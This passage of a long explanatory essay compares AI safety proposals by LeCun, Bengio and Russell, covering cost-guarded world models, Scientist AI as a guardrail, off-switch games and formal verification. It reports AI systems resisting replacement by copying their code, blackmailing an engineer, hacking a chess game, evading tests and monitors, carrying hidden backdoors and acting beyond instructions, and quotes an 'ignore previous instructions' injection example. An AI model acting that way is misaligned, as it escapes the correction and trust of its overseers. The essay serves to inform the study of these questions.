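But a guarantee that the system will minimise predicted cost protects people only to the extent that its predictions are accurate. If the robot mistakes the worker for a stack of boxes and predicts no risk, crossing at once has a predicted cost of only 20 points, the lowest of its options, so it crosses. The world model is itself a neural network, and its training can cover only a tiny share of the situations it might meet, which is LeCun's own complaint about LLMs. Searching for the lowest-cost plan can make this worse because the search may favour plans whose dangers the model underestimates, a problem well known to reinforcement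 learning researchers.

LeCun's lecture includes a partial remedy. The world model can produce a range of plausible outcomes, and the system can plan for the worst of them. The robot would then wait if there was any real chance that the boxes were a person. This helps only if that range includes the harmful outcome.

### JEPA and the evidence so far

LeCun proposes to learn world models with JEPA. In training, one network turns the earlier part of a video into a list of numbers that represents what is happening, and another does the same for the later part. A third network, the predictor, learns to predict the second list from the first. For a video of a car on a tree-lined road, the representation can keep the car's position and speed and leave out the movement of every leaf. A system that had to generate the pixels would need to predict or invent that movement too.

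The networks can easily make every prediction perfect but useless by representing every video with the same numbers. LeCun calls this collapse. One way to prevent it is to penalise prediction errors while also rewarding representations that vary from one video to another and whose numbers carry different information.

Most of the published evidence for the method comes from LeCun's years at Meta. Garrido and colleagues (2025) tested a version called V-JEPA on pairs of videos, one of which was physically impossible, such as one where an object vanished behind a screen. The model's prediction error tended to be larger for the impossible video. Even a version trained on only a week's worth of video did better than chance. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) was trained on over a million hours of video and about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then control robot arms to pick up and place unfamiliar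 objects in laboratories that were not in its training data, by predicting the results of different movements. Meta reported success rates of 65% to 80%.

These results are promising for world models, but they are far from a replacement for ChatGPT. They also provide little evidence about safety. The cost function in the robot experiments measured how far the predicted scene was from a picture of the goal. Meta did not test whether guardrail costs could keep a capable system from doing harm, so that part of LeCun's proposal remains mostly theoretical.

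AMI Labs, which LeCun founded after leaving Meta in late 2025, has raised a lot of money but shown few results so far. In March 2026 it raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion from investors including Nvidia, Jeff Bezos and Eric Schmidt, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). Its first partner is Nabla, a health AI company co-founded by AMI's chief executive, Alex LeBrun. AMI plans applications in industrial control, robotics, wearable devices and health care, but LeCun says these will not arrive within a year.

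Industrial control is a sensible place to begin because a factory has sensors, physical limits that engineers can write down, and a fairly small range of situations. LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss similar uses in science, such as searching for a chemical compound with a desired property. Success in these areas would support LeCun's claims about world models, but designers would still have to find guardrails for a system that deals with people in general.

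### Who can write the costs?

A guardrail against hitting someone is much easier to write than one against deceiving the user, because a robot can measure distance and speed. If designers measure how satisfied the user seems instead of whether the user was deceived, a comforting lie may score better than the truth.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in "LeCun's 'A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence' has an unsolved technical alignment problem" (2023) that nobody knows how to write cost functions that would make a highly capable planner care about people or stay under their control. This matters for LeCun's design because his paper leaves most of the system's motives to fixed cost functions. Byrnes accepts that the design might lead to powerful AI and might even be controllable.

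A second component, the critic, adds to the difficulty. A planner can look only so far ahead, so the paper includes this network, which learns from experience to estimate what the fixed costs will be later on. Designers can fix the original costs, but the critic may learn the wrong lesson from them, such as avoiding situations in which people detect harm as well as those in which harm occurs.

LeCun's general answer to such worries is that engineers will get the cost functions right gradually. In the debate with Brown, he compared guardrails to the social inhibitions that evolution gave people. In a 2023 interview with the South Korean newspaper 중앙일보, *AI에 인류멸종? 1초도 믿은 적 없다"…'딥러닝 아버지' 반기*, he said that aircraft became safe through decades of trial and correction and that AI needs the same process. He has also argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. If it did, he told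 the Financial Times in an interview reported by Gizmodo, Albert Einstein would have been rich and powerful. This argument does not really answer Byrnes, who worries about what a planner would do with a badly written cost function.

The comparison with aircraft is better. Guardrails for a warehouse robot will probably improve in the same way, through trial and error, because its mistakes are visible and engineers can switch it off. The method works as long as each failure is small enough to survive and reveals what went wrong. LeCun is confident of this because he expects AI to improve gradually across many fields. iNews24's *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (2026) reports that in Seoul in October 2026 he ruled out the sudden arrival of an AI able to dominate humanity. Trial and error is much less reassuring if progress is faster than he expects or if a system learns to hide its failures. In either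 case, Byrnes' question needs an answer before anyone builds a very capable version.

### Free models and regulated products

LeCun wants governments to regulate what companies do with AI, but not research or models. In the 2023 newspaper interview, he said consumer products need rules but the technology itself does not, and that delaying research would also delay ways of making AI safer. Under this approach, a medical regulator would examine an AI system that recommends treatments, but nobody would need permission to train or publish the model behind it.

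Part of his reason is a worry, which he repeated at the United Nations, that a few companies in the United States and China will control the AI assistants people rely on for information. He is the chief science adviser to Project Tapestry, in which countries and institutions would jointly train a large open model. Each participant would keep its own data and share only the parameters trained on it.

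He also thinks limits on openness would fail. Observer reported in 2025 that he expected rivals such as China to obtain restricted research anyway after a delay, while the countries that imposed the limits would miss out on improvements made by others.

When companies ask for rules on models, LeCun suspects regulatory capture, where an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. He made this charge in 2023, and again in November 2025 after Anthropic warned of a cyberattack carried out with AI. He told Senator Chris Murphy that people who wanted regulatory capture were manipulating him, according to Fortune (2025). At the VivaTech conference in June 2026, he accused companies like Anthropic of lobbying to make open source illegal, as French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports. Anthropic denies wanting a ban.

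A company can benefit from a rule that the public also needs, so the charge does not settle whether the danger is real. LeCun also has interests in the dispute. Meta published the weights of its Llama models while he worked there, and AMI Labs is developing an alternative to the products he criticises.

LeCun's favourite comparison is with the printing press, which he says spread knowledge as LLMs do now. He likens limits on access to LLMs to the Ottoman rulers' restrictions on printing in Arabic script. NDTV points out that the history is more complicated, since a press in Aleppo was printing in Arabic by 1706 and historians have questioned some accounts of the earlier bans. The comparison also suits chatbots better than agents, because agents can act on information as well as provide it.

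### Unsafe models that he would not restrict

LeCun thinks LLMs are intrinsically unsafe but too weak for their unreliability to be catastrophic, so he can also argue that anyone should be free to publish them. In the debate with Brown, he said that they pose no existential threat at present because they can't plan intelligently. He also thinks that many people overstate the risks of cyberattacks and bioweapons, and that control of AI by a few companies is the greater danger.

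LeCun's position is coherent, but his policy depends on his first claim. If LLMs are hard to control but harmless, governments can leave them alone. As LLMs get better at planning, his second claim, that they are hard to control, becomes a stronger reason to restrict them. ARC-AGI-3 and METR's results therefore matter to his policy even if LLMs never run a factory.

He has also not always described the danger in the same way. At Brown in April 2026, he said that almost no agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and that letting them act anyway might be dangerous. In October, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quoted him as saying that the agents behind the recent incidents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". That is hard to accept in the OpenAI case, where the agents had instructions to use only one specified flaw.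 In Seoul he said that developers can fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers, which sounds much more like the safeguards position than his 2024 lecture does.

These statements are consistent if LeCun means that fine-tuning prevents most dangerous answers and that sandboxes can contain the rest. But a developer who publishes a model's weights gives up both protections. According to TechCentral.ie, he told an audience in Paris, "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no." For an open model with dangerous abilities, a government may have to choose between safety and the spread of knowledge.

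Regulating applications would deal with some of this. A bank that used an unreliable agent to move customers' money would be responsible for the result, whether the model was open or closed. The approach works when the user has a licence, a reputation or money to lose, but a criminal with a downloaded copy may have none of these. It would also have done little about the Hugging Face incident, where a research prototype in an internal test caused the harm and there was no product to regulate.

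## Bengio's objection: imitation and reward produce hidden goals

LeCun thinks today's agents plan too badly to be a serious danger. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him, worries that these agents may be learning to plan for goals nobody gave them. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to develop an alternative he calls Scientist AI. It would estimate what is true and have no goals of its own.

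### Where hidden goals might come from

Bengio traces hidden goals to the two main stages of training. A model first learns to imitate text, much of it written by people who are trying to get something, sometimes by lying or threatening. Reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, even if the developers never intended it. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call the result "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified and that may not be visible in a model's answers.

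Flattery is a mild example, which a system can learn because people tend to reward answers that praise their ideas. Resistance to being switched off is a more serious one. It would help a system achieve almost any goal, from booking a flight to curing a disease, because a system can't act once it is switched off.

In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio cites several experiments. One model learned that a new version was about to replace it and secretly copied its code into the system where the new version would run. Claude 4 sometimes chose to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Another model hacked the computer when it was losing a game of chess. These were tests, some quite contrived, so they show that models can behave like this but not how often they do. They also don't show whether the behaviour came from imitation or from reward. The Hugging Face incident fits Bengio's claim about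 reward rather well, although OpenAI has not shown that rewards caused it.

Bengio wants to change the training objective and the format of the data. In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, he said that Scientist AI could still use transformers, or whatever network works best, along with current training techniques and much of the same data. He compares Scientist AI to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

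### Keeping claims apart from facts

An LLM's training data does not separate true statements from false ones. If a web page says the Earth is flat, the model learns to continue text like that page. For Scientist AI, a program would first turn the page into a record that a particular source made this claim at a particular time. Bengio and colleagues call the process contextualisation and the record a communication act. Even "Hello!", which is neither true nor false, becomes usable in this form because it is true that somebody said it.

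Only direct measurements, proven statements, and the output of programs that someone has run enter the data as facts. Everything else counts as a communication act by default. The system can then learn that the Flat Earth Society says the Earth is accelerating upwards without learning to make that claim itself.

This might also help against prompt injection. If an email contains the words "ignore previous instructions", the system would record that the sender wrote them, and nothing in its training would have rewarded it for obeying. But an attacker might fool the program that does the sorting, and Bengio and colleagues leave such attacks outside their safety argument. They also specify what this program must achieve but not how it would work. A thermometer reading is easy to classify, but a published drug trial is harder because its measurements are also claims made by its authors.

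### The Predictor and the Explainer

The central component is the Predictor, a neural network that takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* uses the example of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the Predictor might return 0.05.

Training pushes the Predictor towards the Bayesian posterior, the probability that results from starting with a prior estimate and updating it on all the data. Suppose a supplement has a 10% prior chance of working. Its manufacturer says it works but would say so either way, so the probability stays at 10%. Then an independent trial reports a benefit. If such trials report a benefit for 80% of supplements that work and 5% of those that don't, the probability rises to

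(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 64%

A thousand more advertisements would leave the figure at 64%, but they would probably make an ordinary LLM more likely to write that the supplement works.

Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for data on the scale of the internet, so the Predictor approximates it. A second component, the Explainer, proposes statements that might account for the evidence, such as "the supplement works" or "the company paid for the trial". The Predictor estimates how likely each statement is, and the system averages over several sets of statements. Whenever someone has made a claim, the Explainer must include the possibility that the claim is true. This trains the Predictor to estimate whether claims are true in subjects where nearly all the data is what people have said.

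Users can read these statements and check the reasoning. The statements resemble the written reasoning of today's models, but each one has a probability, and training penalises inconsistent probabilities. Bengio and colleagues accept that this only partly reveals what a network has learned. Its internal numbers could still encode something that never appears in words.

### Training that ignores consequences

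Even an accurate predictor could have a reason to interfere with the world. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts that his own team, Brazil, will lose the World Cup and then plays badly to prove himself right.

The proposed remedy is a training requirement called consequence-invariance. Training may penalise the Predictor for disagreeing with the posterior, but never for what happens after somebody uses its answers. Developers must fix the dataset before a training run and may not choose between versions of the Predictor by their effects in use. If they later observe the results of a prediction, they can add them to a future model's data as ordinary observations. The requirement rules out rewarding answers because users like them, and any reinforcement learning that favours one future over another. The Predictor can still forecast consequences, including those of publishing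 its own answers.

Bengio and colleagues also define the requirement mathematically. If two Predictors differ only by a rearrangement of future events that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, training must treat them the same way. Swapping heads and tails in every future coin toss is one such rearrangement.

In a simplified version of one of their examples, a number moves up or down one step at a time, and each published prediction shifts the odds. A finished Predictor that treats up and down alike cannot steer the number towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to steer just as hard towards −5. But it could steer the number towards zero, which is its own mirror image. This symmetry therefore excludes many hidden goals but not all. The authors also concede that testers could hardly confirm consequence-invariant training from a system's answers alone.

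### The safety bound

Training starts from random parameters, so it might pass through a dangerous Predictor on the way to an honest one. The paper's main theorem limits the probability of this:

ν_t(A) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The designers first choose a harmful event H, such as the system copying itself to an outside server. They also set a limit, A_safe, on how much the system may add to the risk of H. They measure this in log-odds, which for a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). The symbols in the theorem then have these meanings:

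- A is the set of dangerous Predictors. A Predictor is dangerous if using it behind a guardrail, a check that withholds risky answers, would raise the log-odds of H by more than A_safe compared with never answering at all. The honest posterior supplies the probabilities for this comparison.
- ν_t(A) is the probability that training has produced a member of A at step t.
- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, before training begins, in any group of Predictors with about the same training error.
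- C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within any group.

If at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the chance that training produces one is at most one in a million. If training could make them a billion times more common, the limit would be 100% and therefore uninformative.

The proof takes a few lines once you assume C_bad is finite. The hard part is showing that the two numbers are small. For R_shell, the authors argue that serious harm usually requires many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 messages for each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

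That tiny figure depends on the mistakes being independent, which the paper assumes only for illustration. A single flaw, such as a tendency to treat friendly messages as harmless, could cause all 10,000 mistakes. If 1% of Predictors had that flaw, the share would be at least 1%. Layers of safeguards with a shared blind spot have the same problem.

The argument for a small C_bad is that nothing in training favours dangerous Predictors. This is plausible, but training might favour some feature that happens to be more common among dangerous Predictors. Nobody can calculate C_bad or R_shell directly. Researchers could refute a claimed value of R_shell by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar training errors, but failing to find them would not prove the value correct.

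The full safety case depends on several assumptions:

- Only the honest posterior has zero training error.
- Dangerous Predictors are rare at every level of error, so the harm must require many coordinated mistakes or very large ones.
- Training is consequence-invariant and does not make dangerous Predictors much more common.
- Nobody has chosen the prior or the data to steer the result.
- The data contain enough information for the honest posterior to recognise the danger.
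- Withholding an answer is the safe option, and a guardrail using the exact posterior would keep the total risk within A_safe.
- Any choices made outside the Predictor follow explicit criteria that people have audited.

The argument does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, groups of interacting Predictors, or agents built on top of a Predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) therefore describes the paper as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

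### From theory to experiments

The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. LawZero's *Research* page summarises three other papers, none of which tests a working Scientist AI: a discussion of the dangers of AI agents, a non-technical overview of Scientist AI, and a study of whether existing LLMs can detect disturbances in their own activations.

According to Wiblin, LawZero has two experiments in mind. It would train small models from scratch with the new method and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It would also fine-tune existing open models to behave more like Scientist AI. Fine-tuning could quickly show whether a model can become more honest without losing its abilities, so it may produce the first useful version. But the mathematical guarantees would not cover that version, because the starting model has already learned to imitate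 people.

### A predictor that guards other systems

LawZero's most immediate practical goal is to use the Predictor as a guardrail for existing AI agents. Before an agent acts, ordinary software would use the Predictor to estimate the probability that the action will cause a specified harm, and would block the action if that probability is above a limit. Companies already run classifiers and monitors for this purpose, but Bengio distrusts monitors that are themselves LLMs, since they may be deceptive too.

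The Predictor can check its own answers in the same way. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%. It then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the software withholds it.

The limit should fall as the possible harm grows. Suppose a company will accept an expected loss of at most $100 per action. The highest acceptable probability is then $100 divided by the size of the loss:

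| Possible harm | Loss | Highest acceptable probability |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a day's work | $1,000 | 10% |
| Corrupting a customer database | $1 million | 0.01% |
| Shutting down a power grid | $1 billion | 0.00001% |

The guardrail would allow an action with a 1% chance of deleting a day's work but block one with a 1% chance of corrupting the database. For the power grid, the Predictor would have to distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in 10 million, and there are few past cases to check such estimates against. Even risks within the limit add up. If an agent took a million independent actions, each with the maximum risk allowed for the grid, the chance that at least one shut it down would be about 10%.

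The paper's rule is slightly different, withholding an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a threshold, α. When risks are small, log-odds mostly reflect relative changes. Going from 1% to 2% adds about 0.7, and so does going from one in a million to two in a million, although the first adds 10,000 times as much risk. The rule does not include the severity of the harm, so designers would need to choose a lower α for worse harms.

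When Scientist AI is used as a guardrail, it protects against the kind of system it was meant to replace. The agent is still an LLM trained by imitation and reward, and it may still have hidden goals. In the chemical engineers' terms, LawZero would be adding a much better relief valve to a plant full of cyclohexane. *AI Safety* (2026) proposes several overlapping checks on an AI system, includes Scientist AI among them, and calls the approaches complementary.

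This blurs the division between the two positions. If an honest Predictor could control an untrustworthy agent, safeguards would be enough, and the safeguards camp would only have been wrong about how to build the monitor. If the agent could find harmful actions that the Predictor misses, the agent would need replacing too. Bengio's longer-term plan to build agents from the Predictor suggests that he does not want to rely on the guardrail forever.

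### Turning the Predictor into an agent

A simple program could turn the Predictor into an agent by using it to estimate how likely each of a thousand actions is to achieve some goal, then carrying out the most promising one. Bengio accepts this and wants to use it. He would ask for the probability that an action achieves both the user's goal and a safety goal. The agent's goals would then be ones people had chosen openly, instead of hidden ones that training had produced in the network.

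The result would be much like LeCun's planner, and it too could choose plans whose dangers the model underestimates. Bengio answers that the same model would act as both agent and guardrail, so training would not set one against the other. That removes a reason for the agent to deceive the guardrail, but a search can still exploit errors that don't come from deception. He hopes to extend the mathematical guarantees to such agents, which the published paper leaves to future work. He also concedes that someone could remove the guardrail.

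*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes another route to agency. If a user asked the system how to cure cancer, its answer might include building an agent to do it. A guardrail could withhold that answer, but only if the Predictor detected the danger in the plan. The post also argues that a system cannot learn what causes what without acting on the world or making assumptions about causes. Scientist AI would have some of both, since its data would include experiments people have run and its causal models would assume that causes do not come after their effects. Separate software could also gather new information. But a system that cannot freely choose its own experiments might learn more slowly than one that can.

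### Too expensive or too late

Bengio says that Scientist AI need not cost more to train than an LLM. He thinks it might reason better in unfamiliar situations, because it would learn causes instead of patterns in text. But developers would have to convert all the training data, and averaging over the Explainer's proposals takes extra computing for each answer. A guardrail would also be expensive. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes Bengio as saying that it must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors.

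Wiblin doubted the claim about capability, because companies would presumably invest more in the idea if it were true. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that fierce competition keeps companies focused on small changes to their current methods. LawZero released the paper in July 2026, so what companies do from now on will be better evidence about the claim.

A reader of Wiblin's interview worried more about a predictor's limited ability to act than about its knowledge. An army whose AI only advises soldiers where to aim would be at a disadvantage against one whose AI aims and fires. An agentic Scientist AI might remove that disadvantage, but this part of the proposal has the least published support.

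Critics also say that frontier models are advancing so fast that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter. In April 2026, Bengio said LawZero needed to spend the next year or two on engineering and a stronger demonstration. Five months later, Amodei's warning about swarms of agents covered only the next 6 to 12 months. Bengio replies that even a 1% chance of everyone dying is unacceptable, and that it would be foolish to put all the money into patching current systems.

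This is a good argument for funding Scientist AI, but it doesn't mean the system will be ready any sooner. A fine-tuned guardrail might be ready in time, though without the guarantees, while a frontier-scale version trained from scratch probably would not be unless companies slowed down. Another reader of the interview thought Scientist AI would be more promising after a global ban on superintelligent AI.

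### What Bengio asks of companies and governments

Bengio's most urgent request is that companies not use untrusted AI systems to design the next generation. A deceptive model could hide flaws in its successor, and tests might not expose the model if it recognised that it was being tested. Amodei's proposed waiting period would end after 60 to 90 days, whereas Bengio wants very strong evidence that the model is not deceptive, however long that takes. His condition is stricter but harder to write into law, because legislators would have to decide what evidence is enough.

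Bengio also wants an international agreement, which a group of democratic countries could start. Members would develop advanced AI, including agents, only with Scientist AI or other methods that offer strong assurances of safety. They would promise not to use AI to dominate other countries, and would share its benefits. He asks governments to fund verification research so that rivals such as the United States and China could check each other's compliance.

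This is partly because he now considers a dictatorship built with AI more likely than an accidental loss of control. An honest Predictor would not prevent such a dictatorship, since it could answer a dictator's questions as accurately as a doctor's. LeCun also fears concentrated power, but he wants to spread power by publishing models. Bengio would rather have many countries share control, so that no company or government could decide alone how to use the most powerful systems.

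LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million for his alternative. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* puts Canada's share at C$150 million and Germany's at €100 million. The money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and a computing centre in Canada. LawZero started with just over 15 researchers, according to LawZero (2025), and had raised only about $35 million from donors by April 2026. But training a Scientist AI on the scale of today's frontier models would cost billions.

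## Russell's objection: no one can prove that these models are safe

If its assumptions hold, Bengio's theorem would put an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous system. Stuart Russell wants developers to offer a guarantee like this before they release any powerful AI, and he thinks no company can offer one for an LLM. He objects that companies make AI pursue objectives that people cannot specify correctly, and that they build it from networks nobody understands.

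### Wrong objectives and unknown ones

A machine may pursue a fixed objective that its designers got wrong. Russell calls this the "King Midas problem", after the king who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and found that this included his food. His example is the software that chooses what people see on social media. If its objective is clicks, it can show users what they like, or it can gradually change them so that their clicks are easier to predict. Theory and simulations suggest that it does the second, but Russell told the Senate that the companies' secrecy had prevented the large experiments that could test this.

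A more capable machine with a wrong objective would also have a reason to stop people from correcting it. Russell sums this up as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and Bengio makes the same point about machines that resist being switched off.

Russell thinks the problem is worse with LLMs because nobody knows what their objectives are. In 2023, Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, spent pages telling the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Russell suspects that the conversation activated a goal the model had learned from human writing. The model may instead have been continuing a love story without pursuing any goal, and nobody could look inside the network to find out which explanation was right.

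Good test results don't prove that a model is safe either. Russell's research group found that an average player could beat Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human by playing in an unusual but legal style. Other researchers have shown that whoever trains a network can hide a backdoor in it that no practical test will find. Parts of Russell's 2023 testimony are out of date, such as the claim that LLMs cannot add long numbers. But his objection that LLMs are opaque applies to capable models too, and it matters more as they improve.

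Russell proposes the assistance game to address the problem of wrong objectives. It would not make a neural network easier to understand, and he looks to mathematical proof for that second problem.

### A machine that is unsure what people want

An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a person and a machine share a payoff, but only the person knows what determines it. The machine starts with probabilities for what the person might want and revises them as it observes what the person does. This gives the machine a reason to ask questions and the person a reason to teach it.

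*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applied this to Russell's coffee problem. A machine considering an action can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the person its plan and wait while she decides whether to press the off switch.

Suppose an AI assistant could book its user a flight that she cannot cancel. It estimates a probability of 0.7 that the flight suits her, which would be worth +50, and a probability of 0.3 that it clashes with something important, which would be worth −60. The user knows which is true. The assistant's options are worth:

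- book at once: 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × (−60) = 17
- switch itself off: 0
- wait for her decision: 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 0 = 35

Waiting is worth 18 more than booking at once because she prevents an expected loss of 18. This gives the assistant a reason to leave the off switch alone, although nobody programmed it to be obedient. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the other options. It is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad.

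The result depends on her decision carrying information. If a random power cut stopped the assistant 30% of the time, waiting would be worth 0.7 × 17, or 11.9, and the assistant would do better to book without waiting.

### When the machine should stop waiting

People make mistakes. If the user chooses wrongly with probability q, whether or not the flight suits her, waiting is worth

35(1 − q) − 18q = 35 − 53q

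This falls below 17 once q is more than about 34%, so an assistant with this much doubt would still defer to a fairly unreliable user. A more confident assistant has less patience:

| Assistant's confidence that the flight suits her | Value of booking at once | Value of waiting for a perfect user | User's error rate above which booking at once is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17 | 35 | 34% |
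| 90% | 39 | 45 | 12% |
| 99% | 48.9 | 49.5 | 1.2% |
| 100% | 50 | 50 | 0% |

If a machine is already certain what a person wants, waiting for that person's approval won't improve its decisions, and will make them worse on average if the person sometimes makes mistakes. Not waiting is sometimes right. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

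The dangerous case is a machine that is certain and wrong. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Ryan Carey, who showed that a machine with mistaken starting beliefs about people's values or rationality can resist correction even inside an assistance game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that too much uncertainty is also a problem, because the machine will defer so often that it is of little use. Designers would therefore have to get the machine's uncertainty about right. This is easier than writing down everything people want, but it is still a specification they could get wrong.

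The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, drops this assumption. In its example, a user wants an AI to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether its code is old or new. Old code is worth +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0. New code is worth −5 on version 1.0, where it crashes the computer, and +5 on version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely.

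If the AI always waits, her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average of 1. If the AI runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is new, the average rises to 1.75. So even an AI that completely shares the goals of a perfectly rational user should bypass her half the time. If it could tell her which code it had, it could always wait and the average would be 2. But Garber and colleagues also found that a limited ability to communicate can make an AI defer less. This is awkward for Russell's proposal, because an agent that has just read thousands of files will usually know a lot that its user doesn't.

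Assistance games are also far from ready for general use. Russell told the Senate in 2023 that the technology was nowhere near ready to be a compulsory template. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero as the first method to solve assistance games at scale. Researchers demonstrated it in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible goals.

Russell also counts reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind ChatGPT, as a special case of an assistance game. Both use people's choices to infer what they want. But ChatGPT's training treats the resulting score as the true objective, whereas Russell would keep the machine uncertain about the objective even after training.

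### A model, a specification and a proof

The machine in an assistance game could still be an opaque neural network, and then nobody could confirm that it was uncertain in the right way. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to guarantee safety without understanding the network. Russell, Bengio and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark are among the co-authors.

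Their framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification in every situation the world model allows, or that the probability of failure stays below some limit.

One of their examples is an LLM that translates software from C, an old programming language that makes memory errors easy, into Rust, a newer one designed to prevent them. A C function might copy a message from the internet into a 256-byte space, using the length the sender declares without checking it. An attacker could then declare a length over 256 bytes and overwrite the memory next to that space.

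The world model for this job might include the assumptions that a message can contain any bytes and declare any length, and that an attacker controls the message but cannot tamper with the computer's memory chips. The specification might require the Rust function to give the same result as the old one for valid messages of up to 256 bytes, reject all others, and never write outside its space. It can't require the two functions to behave identically, because that would preserve the old function's flaw.

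The LLM then writes the Rust function and a proof that it meets the specification. A small conventional program, the verifier, checks every step of the proof. There are more than 10^600 possible messages of full length, so testers could try a billion and miss the one that does damage, but the proof covers every message. If the LLM leaves out the length check, no valid proof exists and the verifier rejects the code. This holds whether the LLM made a mistake or had a hidden goal, as long as the specification excludes the flaw.

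Dalrymple and colleagues think a world model will often be easier to understand than the AI itself. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a program that plays chess well.

Specifications become much harder to write as a system's job gets broader. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, someone would have to define harm and model what people do with the advice. A rough substitute for that definition, such as a list of forbidden topics, may work in ordinary conversations but fail once a system searches for answers that satisfy the list. The framework grades verification from level 0 to level 10, with strong guarantees starting at level 8. Testing a model with automated attacks, as OpenAI did with Astra, would count as roughly level 4.

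### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson argued against this approach in "Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety", a 2024 post on LessWrong. A proof is about symbols, so it applies to the physical world only as far as the model of that world is accurate and someone has measured the starting conditions. Nobody has good enough models or measurements for the dangers people fear most, such as a new pathogen.

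The problem exists even in software. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware. In some memory chips, a program can flip stored bits by repeatedly reading neighbouring ones. If an attacker did this to the computer running the Rust function, the proof would still be valid, but the world model would be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues also concede that a perfect model of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells.

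One of their replies is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the probability that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe for n steps has at least a (1 − ε)^n chance of being safe in reality. LeCun uses the same formula against LLMs, and here too the guarantee weakens with every step. With a one-in-10,000 chance of error per step, the guaranteed probability of safety is 99% over 100 steps and 37% over 10,000. That is a good reason to approve a system for short periods and keep checking whether its surroundings still match the model, both of which the framework recommends.

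People are particularly hard to predict, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a model could allow for a range of human behaviour instead. A proof would then not rely on predicting exactly what people will do, but there may be little that anyone can prove. If a self-driving car's model allows any pedestrian to step into the road at any moment, no one can prove that the car can safely pass a busy pavement at 50 km/h. If the model assumes that pedestrians usually look first, the guarantee depends on that assumption being correct.

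They also argue, less convincingly, that if an AI can carry out complicated, dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough to model. But an attacker needs only one plan to work and can adjust it along the way, while a verifier has to rule out every harmful plan in advance.

Their best reply is that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and in a world model they are at least written down. A regulator can challenge a stated assumption about pedestrians but not one that is implicit in a network's training data. This is a strong argument for explicit models but a weaker one for proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that a better understanding of engineering cut the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Bridge engineers mostly achieved this with approximate models and large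 safety margins rather than proofs.

### What happened to the gatekeeper

Dalrymple had a chance to try the idea at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research. Its £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, began in 2024. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would use world models and proofs to control the risks of other AI agents. ARIA hoped for safety guarantees like the ones people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation.

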